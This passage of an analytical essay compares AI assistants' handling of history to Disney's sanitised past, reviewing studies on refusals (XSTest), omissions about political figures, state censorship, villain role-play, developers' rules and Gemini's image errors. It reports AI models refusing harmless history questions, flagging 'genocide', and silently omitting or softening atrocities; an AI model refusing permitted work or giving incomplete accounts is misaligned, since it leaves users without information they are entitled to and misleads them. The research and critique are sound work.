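The old texts are also a selection. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports the researcher Ahmad's argument that such models are never neutral, because they depend on which documents survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate. TypewriterLM's collection leans towards American publications, with some British additions and no records from other English-speaking regions. TimeCapsule's makers say it underrepresents working-class and colonised people and oral traditions. Models in other languages, such as Wieszcz-XIX and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which uses pre-modern Chinese works,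 widen the range of sources but do not fill those gaps.

Official papers about a famine in British India, for example, may record the cost of relief in detail but nothing that a starving family said. A model trained on them could give an account as incomplete as a theme park's, even without any tuning. A period model is therefore a useful record of what certain people published, but it is not a full and honest account that can be used to measure what an assistant omits.

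### Models in the role of villains

Having assistants play fictional characters is another way to test whether they can speak for people whose values they should not share. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 versions of well-known models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, play 800 characters from existing stories, with 200 at each of four moral levels. AI raters looked for speech, thoughts and actions that did not fit a character's listed traits, and gave lower scores for more lapses or more serious ones.

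The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between good people with flaws and egoists.

Yi and colleagues say that models often replace villains' manipulation with crude aggression. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match in which she insults him and he shoves her. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that had the best score for villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Replacing manipulation with aggression simplifies villains rather than sweetening them, and recalls Sayers's remark about the gore in Disney's films. It would also distort historical fiction, since many of the officials who ran empires or organised deportations did so in calm and courteous letters.

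Yi and colleagues blame safety tuning, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. They note that Claude models, known for strong safety tuning, ranked only tenth to sixteenth for villains despite being near the top of a general chatbot ranking. But they tested no base models and did not measure how much safety tuning any model had received. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they do not describe as especially safety-tuned, had the two lowest scores for villains.

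Their figures for individual traits also fit the explanation poorly. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had the highest average penalty at every moral level, though it is not obvious why safety tuning would suppress it. Loyal villains lost more points than cruel or manipulative ones. Some violent characters were among the easiest to play, including Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*. Schemers may be difficult for models mainly because a convincing deception takes more skill to write than an outburst. Human writers given the same scenes might also do worse with schemers, but the study did not include human writers.

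## Refusals, developers' rules and the Gemini image case

Researchers can trace refusals to safety tuning more directly than they can trace other effects. When a model declines a harmless question, the cause is usually some kind of safety measure, whereas a model may write an unconvincing villain because it lacks skill.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and, for comparison, 200 harmful requests. Twenty-five of the harmless questions ask about sensitive historical events, such as "What happened on the Trail of Tears?" (the forced removal of Native Americans from the south-eastern United States). The researchers tested models from 2023, so the results are now of historical interest. The table counts only complete refusals and complete answers.

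| Model | History questions refused (%) | All harmless questions refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 32 | 38 | 0 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 0 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused eight of the 25 history questions and would not engage with any question that mentioned Hitler. Without the prompt, it refused only one and readily explained why Hitler had invaded Poland. It still answered none of the harmful requests in full, so on this test the prompt caused seven more refusals of history questions and added almost no protection. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after this and other criticism.

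Llama 2's refusals probably came from its safety tuning and its prompt together. Mistral's model, which the company described as intentionally unmoderated, answered every history question even when the researchers gave it a safety prompt, though that prompt differed from Llama 2's. Röttger and colleagues think Llama 2 had learned to react to words such as "killing" rather than to the meaning of the question, perhaps because its safety examples used those words mostly in harmful requests. They could not check this because Meta had not published the examples.

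GPT-4 answered all 25 history questions and only one of the harmful requests, so a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests without refusing to discuss history. However, the test does not measure sanitisation. The researchers counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so an account of the Trail of Tears that left out the deaths would have passed.

More recent models seldom refuse to answer, at least when asked about controversial books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) ran 40,800 tests on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models declined in 0.07 per cent of cases, or about 29 times. Instead, they added warnings and hedges, whose number varied with the type of book and depended heavily on how the question was worded.

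This is only indirect evidence about history, since discussing a novel differs from describing a massacre. Models can also still refuse often on other subjects, such as Zahraei and colleagues' survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa. But if the main safety measure is now a warning, refusal rates are a poor measure of how a model treats an unpleasant subject. A warning does not sanitise the frank account that follows, but it does make accounts of different subjects sound more alike.

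### Silent omissions about political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured both refusals and omissions in answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The answers, in up to six languages, came from 14 models made in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. Most of the models date from 2024.

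The models refused 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 requests. Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals by their likely source. An error message, or an identical reply to many different questions, suggests a separate filter, while a refusal in varied wording probably comes from the model's training. Google's Gemini produced by far the most error messages when its default safety filters were on. Some refusals that Gemini users saw may therefore have come from a filter rather than from safety tuning.

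Some answers counted as refusals were not really refusals. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the AI judge marked this as a refusal. Mistral's model apparently failed to recognise a misspelling of the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress.

Omissions are harder to count because somebody has to decide what a fair answer would include. Noels and colleagues used a separate model to record whether each description linked the person to particular crimes, human rights or development goals. If at least 80 per cent of the models being tested mentioned a link, such as an accusation of genocide against Stalin, they counted it as an omission when any other model left it out. They counted missing praise in the same way.

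By this measure, GPT-4o left out a widely mentioned crime for 9 per cent of 310 political figures born in a group of developed countries. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and the Russian model YandexGPT tended to omit more than the others. They also wrote shorter answers on average, and the researchers did not adjust for length, so brevity may explain part of the difference, as with the museum labels.

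The majority rule also misses sanitisation that many models share. Suppose 14 models describe a general who ordered a massacre. If 12 mention the massacre, the study records an omission for each of the other two. If only seven mention it, fewer than 80 per cent agree, so the study records no omissions, although half the models left it out. The result is the same if none mention it. The method can identify a model that softens the past more than other models do, but it cannot show whether assistants as a group soften it, which is what the comparison with Disney suggests.

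Models that refused often were seldom the ones that omitted often. Wenxiaoyan, for example, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them, so a low refusal rate does not guarantee a frank answer. This example rests on little data, though, because the models agreed on an accusation for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

### State censorship and safety tuning

In Chinese models, what looks like safety tuning may be government censorship. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, DeepSeek's model replied that it could not answer and was designed to be "helpful and harmless". Ordinary safety tuning produces similar wording, but a biography of a peace activist is not dangerous to the reader.

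Noels and colleagues point out that China's rules for generative AI require systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and also forbid them to promote terrorism, violence or discrimination. A developer can use filtered training data, examples of refusals and separate filters to meet both requirements.

The subjects a model avoids can help tell the two apart. A model that has learned to be cautious about violence should be cautious about massacres in any country. If it describes the American massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in detail but will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square, caution about violence cannot be the reason. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, and that two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia.

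But refusing most often about domestic figures does not prove state censorship. With its default filters on, Gemini also refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, and Google may have wanted only to avoid controversy about politicians its users would recognise. To show censorship, researchers need evidence that a model protects a government's preferred account of events, which they cannot get by counting refusals.

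Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer gives better evidence. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited it by looking for content that appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer. This avoids the weakness of the majority rule, because the reasoning shows that the model had the information. Answers are usually shorter than the reasoning behind them and will omit some facts for that reason alone, so the test is whether they omit politically sensitive facts more often than others.

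State censorship can also affect models that no government controls. Noels and colleagues cite research by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. The effect disappeared in Traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This is probably because mainland websites had removed the material before developers collected their training text. A company outside China can therefore sell a model that sanitises Chinese history without having tuned it to do so.

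In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel reject the distinction between safety tuning and censorship. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by states or companies, and argue that "alignment" is a flattering name for it. For example, in the months before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in its system prompt to refuse general questions about voting in the United States. They also argue that companies have a legal reason to suppress too much, because courts may hold them responsible for text their models write. Disney had a similar incentive to avoid the subject of slavery.

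They are right that the technical methods are the same, and they do not claim that all censorship is wrong. But the definition covers both a ban on mentioning Tiananmen and a ban on bomb instructions, so it is too broad to explain why a particular account is soft. It also misses some of the softening at issue here, because nobody intentionally suppresses anything when raters merely prefer gentle prose and a model learns from their choices.

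### The case for humanities scholars

Historians have complained about refusals from their own experience. In the Times Higher Education article *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson accept that companies need to limit what models discuss, but argue that people without training in the humanities set those limits badly. They say humanities scholars should therefore help test models and sit on the boards that oversee them. They also want companies to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters.

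Their evidence is a set of incidents. Researchers preparing a conference asked an AI system for a poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The system flagged "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies" instead. In another case, Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document, with a message that it could not complete the task. They also note that OpenAI's list of the expertise it sought for its network of safety testers left out the humanities, and that an Anthropic policy from June 2024 mentioned expert testing but not academics.

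"G Studies" is a clear case of sanitisation because it replaces the name of a crime with a letter. However, the article does not identify the system, and a single poster does not show how often this happens. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson say that nobody knows how much historical material these systems suppress. Some of their other examples have nothing to do with safety. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore sources which said that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

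The article also does not show that a historian on the testing team would have prevented any of these incidents. The 25 history questions in *XSTest* exposed Llama 2's refusals. Computer scientists and linguists could write similar questions without much help, and a tester can recognise a refusal without knowing the history. Historians would be more useful for finding omissions, because only someone who has studied the Holodomor can tell whether a fluent account of the famine has left out the people responsible.

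### What developers tell their models to do

Companies also publish rules for their models, so readers can check whether companies instruct them to soften history. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, permits frank accounts of terrible events. It generally bars extreme gore but makes an exception for scientific, historical and news contexts. It forbids praise for violent extremists but allows factual discussion of them in historical analysis and education. One of its sample answers, about the Islamic State group, mentions mass killings and executions.

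OpenAI also treats needless refusal as a fault. In one of its examples, a user asks for American test scores by ethnicity and parents' education. OpenAI approves an answer that gives the figures and adds that many factors influence them, and labels a refusal "Unwilling to discuss facts".

The rules are stricter about how a model presents prejudice. In another example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains that its language is dehumanising. An answer that quotes the same words but says only that the slogan was common at the time breaks the rule because it lacks critical framing.

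A student therefore gets the leaflet with a commentary. This does not sanitise the leaflet, and the user in the example had asked for the explanation. But a model that applied the rule widely could not easily imitate a racist author of the past. It might also add similar condemnations to very different sources, making them more uniform, much as Bard's closing lessons made its accounts of massacres more alike.

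An earlier version of the Model Spec came close to banning sanitisation by omission. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it prohibited models from steering users by emphasising some perspectives and leaving out others. But the rule concerned viewpoints more than facts, and a model that applied it carelessly to an atrocity might produce false balance.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This definition would rule out a false account of the Kyshtym disaster more clearly than a vague one.

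Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that models should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless asked to take a side. Under that exception, a user could ask for a patriotic account of a war. An update two months earlier, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and this may limit what such a user can obtain.

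Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text and the old one "philosophically and practically similar". The permission to describe historical violence has therefore probably survived. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and that it described the cuts as removing style guidance. The cuts might make answers less sentimental, but without the guidance on curiosity, answers might also include fewer unexpected details about a place.

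Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

OpenAI's rules count against the idea that the company tells its models to soften history, but they don't show that its models are frank. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the rules, and Constantin reports the same admission about the 2026 version. Written rules change a model only through training, which raters' own tastes also affect. In Ortu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did soften some of its answers.

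### Gemini's pictures of the past

Google's image generator is the best-documented case of a company unintentionally distorting history. In early February 2024, Google added the ability to create pictures of people to its Gemini app. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and complaining that the app seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

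Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and pictures of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

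The tuning for variety did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had wanted neither result, and that a request for people in a specific cultural or historical context should produce an accurate picture.

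Google's immediate change was to pause the feature. Raghavan promised to improve it significantly and test it extensively before it returned, but did not describe a technical fix. It is also unclear from the explanation what "tuning" meant. Google could have trained the image model further, or it could have had Gemini add words such as "diverse" to users' requests before passing them on. The second method would be closer to a system prompt than to safety tuning.

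Even so, this is stronger evidence of a cause than most comparisons between finished models provide, because Google traced the distortion to its own tuning. ChatGPT showed a similar fault in Hejazi and colleagues' conversations when it alternated between male and female truck drivers. In both cases, a default that suits an unspecified group misrepresents a real one. It is less clear that Google's aim counts as safety. Avoiding stereotypes helps prevent offence, but Raghavan presented the variety mainly as a way to make the product work well for everyone.

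Like Disney's Main Street, the images show the past as people today might prefer it to have been. A picture of a racially mixed German unit in 1943 would mislead someone learning about the army, because it hides the central fact that the Nazi state organised itself around racial exclusion.

Otherwise the resemblance is poor. Disney's designers removed unwanted elements on purpose, while Google apologised for a default that it had failed to limit. The tuning was also meant to increase variety, whereas Schickel complained that Disney reduced it. Still, putting the same mix of people into every century is also a kind of uniformity. The pictures did not reassure anyone, either. Like the audience that laughed at Nixon in the Hall of Presidents, users noticed the error at once, because they already knew what German soldiers had looked like. Readers of a written account that leaves out who was excluded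 from an army have no such obvious clue.

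## Where the comparison with Disney fails

### Who writes the account

Disney's designers finish an attraction before visitors see it, and they control small details. The writer Richard Snow toured both American parks in the 1980s and described them in an essay that now appears as American Heritage's *Disney* (2025). Snow looked up at the false upstairs windows of Florida's Main Street and saw wallpaper or the corner of a dresser, never the back of a stage set. Bryman quotes a promise to investors, in the prospectus for Disney's Paris park, that in each themed area "intrusions and distractions from the theme are minimised".

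The comparison with Disney fails on authorship. A critic can ask Disney's designers why the American Adventure leaves out labour unions. An assistant's developers choose the training text, write rules and reward some kinds of answer, but the model generates a new account of Liverpool's history for each request. If one answer leaves out the slave trade, probably nobody decided that it should.

Assistants should have an advantage over Disney rides, because a user can ask them for what is missing. Models often have the facts they omit. ChatGPT, for example, gave Hejazi and colleagues the real figures for truck drivers as soon as they asked.

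But a follow-up question helps only someone who suspects an omission. A reader who learns that a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym can ask how many people had to leave their homes, but one who reads only about an "industrial accident" has no reason to ask about radiation. Ortu and colleagues point out that sanitised answers keep a professional tone, so they do not raise the doubts an openly false claim might.

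Summaries of testimony have the same problem. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports researcher Dr Burzlaff's complaint that ChatGPT ignored how much survivors suffered emotionally. A student who has not heard the recording cannot ask about a moment that the summary leaves out.

Anyone can ask a model "What have you left out?" without knowing the subject. The model might then supply the missing facts, but it could also reply with minor details, or invent something grim because the question implies that something is missing. Researchers could easily test this by asking the question after the softened answers that Ortu and colleagues collected and counting how often the missing facts appear.

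The same flexibility lets users obtain falsehoods, since the assistants in that study usually wrote a revisionist account when asked for one.

### Selling pleasure and avoiding complaints

According to Bryman, Walt Disney thought of Disneyland as an answer to the grimy amusement parks where he had taken his daughters. He wanted adults to enjoy it as much as children did, and he sold them nostalgia, which an unpleasant history would have spoiled.

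Like Disney, developers of assistants want to please their users, but they also have to prevent harm and protect their reputations. A pleasant account of a beach resort or a festival serves all these aims, because few people complain when it leaves out problems such as sewage. Even a neutral account of a genocide could cause a scandal, so the safe choice is to condemn the genocide. Where people still dispute who was to blame, a warning against simple judgements protects the company from criticism by both sides. These motives should therefore lead assistants to describe places cheerfully, comment morally on atrocities, and add caveats about national guilt.

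Disney's Main Street has no equivalent of the caveats. Snow knew that the real main street of Marceline, Missouri, had been rutted and treeless, but in his essay he mentions no sign about this for visitors to the park.

The audit of Second World War atrocities by Makhortykh and colleagues only partly fits the prediction. ChatGPT warned against generalising, especially when a question concerned a particular group's responsibility. In one answer, it described blaming a whole nationality for the actions of a few collaborators as unfair. It also moralised in every English answer about atrocities against Ukrainians. But Bard and Bing Chat seldom moralised in answers to general questions about the Holocaust, although a careless answer on that subject would probably do a company the most damage. Some of those questions were about the number of victims, which may not invite comment.

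Bing Chat moralised in more than 60 per cent of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians, but in none of its English answers to the same questions. Fear of scandal would not explain this difference, because a company would fear a scandal in English too. But the researchers asked each question only once in each language, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Makhortykh and colleagues also counted a single negative word such as "horrific" as moralising, though many historians would use that word about Babyn Yar, where the Germans killed about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. They did not count moral comments in textbooks or encyclopedias, so their figures do not establish that assistants moralise more than people do. They also tested only finished products. Nobody appears to have counted the moral comments in a model's accounts of the past before and after tuning,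 so safety tuning is a plausible but unproven cause of the moralising.

In a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Todd Presner and other members of a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, make a more sweeping criticism. They write that language models have an "optimism bias" that turns atrocities into redemption stories with a moral. They list stock phrases such as "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope", and compare the effect to generic stock footage in a film. They also say that developers do not publish their models' ethical guardrails and intend them mainly to protect the company from legal liability.

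Like Bard's closing lessons, the stock phrases support the comparison with Disney, but the chapter does not count them. It also offers no evidence about what developers intend. The claim about secrecy is too strong because OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, although companies reveal much less about their safety examples and filters.

Better figures may come from the same laboratory. *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* (Brenner, 2026) describes a three-year project that will include repeated tests of how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust. These tests could show whether the moral lessons become more or less common as companies update their models, but the cause of any change would be hard to identify because an update can alter the training text, the tuning and the system prompt at once.

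Caution can produce a comforting account even when comfort is not the aim. When a journalist at The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, tried an early Google AI search tool, it kept to a few vetted sources and broad statements, such as that the Nazis used propaganda. The closest it came to distorting the Holocaust was repeating that "many people" had stood against the Nazis and protected Jews. The comparison of motives therefore holds in part. A developer's fear of complaints can lead to the same reassuring story as Disney's wish to entertain, but it can also lead to condemnation and warnings, which Disney had little reason to add.

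### Accounts that were selective from the start

Disney and assistants both rework material that was already selective. Bryman traces the parks to Coney Island, the world's fairs and the Chicago Railroad Fair of 1948, which surrounded its trains with a model dude ranch, a French Quarter and an Indian Quarter. The fairs had presented technology as continuous progress long before Exxon and General Motors did so at Epcot.

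Disney's changes are usually easier to see, however. A critic can read *Billy Bathgate*, watch the film and list the differences. An assistant's account of Lagos has no single original, because it draws on many pages written by journalists, tourist boards, governments and residents.

Qadri and colleagues think that PaLM, the model they studied, repeated a pattern from Western press coverage of Africa. They cite Toussaint Nothias, who found that this coverage favours terms such as "corruption", "poverty" and "economic growth". PaLM likewise mentioned the economy more often in its descriptions of African cities than in those of other cities. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the researchers did not examine PaLM's training text and so could not trace any description to its source. They leave open whether that text included too few African accounts of African cities or the model failed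 to learn from those it included.

To tell whether an omission comes from the training data or from later tuning, researchers would need to measure how often the same fact appears in web pages, the base model's answers and the assistant's answers. Suppose 60 of every 100 web pages about eighteenth-century Liverpool mention the slave trade. If the base model also mentions it in 60 of 100 answers but the assistant does so in only 20, later training has caused the drop. If all three mention it 20 times in 100, the assistant has inherited the omission.

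The causes can also combine, as they would if tuning made the tourist brochures' version of Liverpool the assistant's usual answer.

Adding more text does not fully correct a pattern that a model has inherited from its training data. Qadri and colleagues argue that equal amounts of data about each region would not be enough, because how the texts portray people also matters. For example, another million pages about investment in Lagos would lengthen the model's account of the city but leave it just as one-sided.

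### One story for everywhere or one for each place

Disneyfication is one of several ideas that could explain why accounts sound alike. The table compares some of the findings with Disneyfication and three other ideas: McDonaldization, Disneyization and Adichie's "single story".

| Idea | What it predicts | A finding that fits | A finding that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disneyfication | Every subject becomes pleasant and sounds alike | GPT-4 praised all 742 books it reviewed | PaLM went straight to the civil war when it described Mogadishu |
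| McDonaldization | Every subject gets the same format | GPT-4o mini gave nearly every country's stories the same plot | PaLM favoured different themes for European and African cities |
| Disneyization | Local colour varies while the format stays the same | GPT-4o mini's Norwegian stories had forest spirits and its Ghanaian ones had dances | GPT-4o's suggestions led to essays about Diwali with little local colour |
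| Single story | Each place gets one simple theme | PaLM 2 recommended South Asian cities mainly for spiritual journeys | GPT-4o mini used the same plot for different countries |

The single story fits descriptions of cities and travel advice best, because the models described some places flatteringly and others grimly or not at all. Qadri and colleagues connect it to an older idea from media studies, "symbolic annihilation", the sociologist Gaye Tuchman's phrase for how the media leave groups out or reduce them to caricatures. A model can omit or caricature a city without making it sound pleasant.

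McDonaldization is the better fit for stories and reviews. Of Ritzer's four principles, efficiency and predictability clearly apply, since an assistant produces an account in seconds and its accounts tend to resemble one another. Control applies through the developer's rules. Bryman thought calculability, the emphasis on what a company can count, was the weakest match for Disney's parks. It applies more clearly to assistants, because preference tuning often reduces the quality of an answer to a single score and trains the model to raise it.

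However, McDonaldization does not explain why a model leaves out one fact and keeps another. The reviews would have been just as standardised if they had all been hostile. The comparison with Disney is still useful for understanding the shift towards praise and harmony that several studies found.

None of these ideas fits the chatbots' answers about wartime Ukraine very well. Makhortykh and colleagues found that both the facts and the moral comments varied with the chatbot, the language and the atrocity. They contrast this with research on image generators, which tend to make pictures of the recent past more alike. Unlike visitors to Disney's Hall of Presidents, who see the same show, two students who ask about the same massacre in English and Russian may therefore read different accounts of it.

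### Friendliness without a performer

An assistant's constant cheerfulness resembles that of Disney's park staff. Bryman's 1999 article calls this "emotional labour", which he later renamed performative labour. According to the article, many of the staff were gruff with visitors in Disneyland's early days, so the company created a training programme that taught "friendly phrases" along with the smile. Developers do something similar when they train a model on friendly example answers and reward the replies that raters like.

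The comparison is weaker for labour. Park staff have to manage their own feelings during a long shift, and some resent it. Ritzer argued that fast-food companies care much more about what their workers do than about how they feel. Preference tuning similarly rewards only the words of an answer, so it is closer to a restaurant's script than to Disney's training.

Cheerfulness also has a different purpose at Disney than in a chatbot. Bryman says that smiling staff seem not to be working, which keeps visitors from thinking about work while they eat and shop. Chatbot users don't need that distraction. More importantly, an assistant can be friendly without softening history. It can thank a user warmly for asking about the Holodomor and then explain exactly who took the grain. The comparison with performative labour therefore holds in part for an assistant's manner, but it is not evidence about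 what the assistant leaves out.

### Visitors who want a pleasant past and readers who want facts

Bethanee Bemis, a specialist at the National Museum of American History, defends Disney's version of history as a shared dream. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How Disney Came to Define What Constitutes the American Experience*, she accepts that it can remove what is controversial or unsavoury, but thinks many visitors value it as "a folk history we would like to have", which gives them a sense of optimism and unity and shows the country they hope to become. About 25 million people saw the parks' parades for the bicentennial of American independence in 1976, and new citizens have taken their oath on Main Street.

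Snow similarly argues that Disneyland's Main Street captures the confidence that people of the period really felt, and that being "only part of the story does not make it a lie". Sinclair Lewis found hypocrisy in the same kind of town in his novel *Main Street*, and Snow says that neither Lewis nor Disney was wrong. Snow first saw Disneyland at ten and credits it with the interest in the past that became his career.

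Bemis is interpreting visitors rather than reporting a survey of them, and Snow is one visitor with an unusual career. Still, their defence is reasonable for a theme park, as long as visitors understand that they are seeing a selective version of the past, because someone who enjoys Main Street as a fantasy has not learned anything false about 1900.

People seem to use chatbots more for reference than for entertainment. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, while a quarter or fewer used them for fun. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Three in ten thought chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5 per cent thought chatbots made them less informed.

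Unlike that survey, a smaller one asked about history. Makhortykh's *The Mnemonic Paradox* reports that, in a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in each country, 18.6 per cent of American and 12.7 per cent of German respondents had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh adds that chatbot users have little need to open another source, because they already have an answer.

Using a chatbot for information does not prove that a person believes it. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on what people remember from a chatbot's answers. In the first, 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a text adapted from a university blog. Readers of the summary answered more factual questions correctly. The second, with about 1,900 people and text from Wikipedia, had the same result, whether or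 not readers knew that AI had written the summary.

ChatGPT had an advantage in the first experiment. The researchers had it write five factual questions based on the blog text, then gave it the questions and answers and told it to cover them in its summary. The blog's writers had no such list. The result may therefore show that people remember more from a text written around the test. It also cannot show what happens when a summary leaves something out, because the design ensured that the summary included the tested facts.

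Shu and colleagues found that the framing of an accurate summary can affect even readers who might be expected to resist it. Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved conservative readers about 0.19 points in a liberal direction on the five-point scale, roughly as far as they moved liberals. Summaries with a conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives. Ordinary summaries had a small effect across the whole sample, but the researchers detected no effect within any one political group.

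These experiments show that people remember AI summaries and can be influenced by them. They do not prove that readers treated the text as fact, because a film can also change opinions. People's reasons for using the tools are stronger evidence that they do treat it as fact. In another chapter of the collection by Lee and colleagues, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman note that the public allows some artistic licence in films and novels but expects a web search to lead to credible sources. People also have to choose to see a film, whereas AI summaries increasingly appear in everyday searches.

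The comparison fails because the audiences differ, and it probably understates the harm of each softened answer. A reader who believes an assistant's account is accurate has less reason to look for what it leaves out than a park visitor who came for a parade. The total harm also depends on how often assistants soften history and how often readers check other sources.

Some readers do seem to look beyond ChatGPT's summary. Ehrenreich and Goldman report that visits from ChatGPT to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025. But they cannot tell how many other people saw the link but didn't click because the summary satisfied them.
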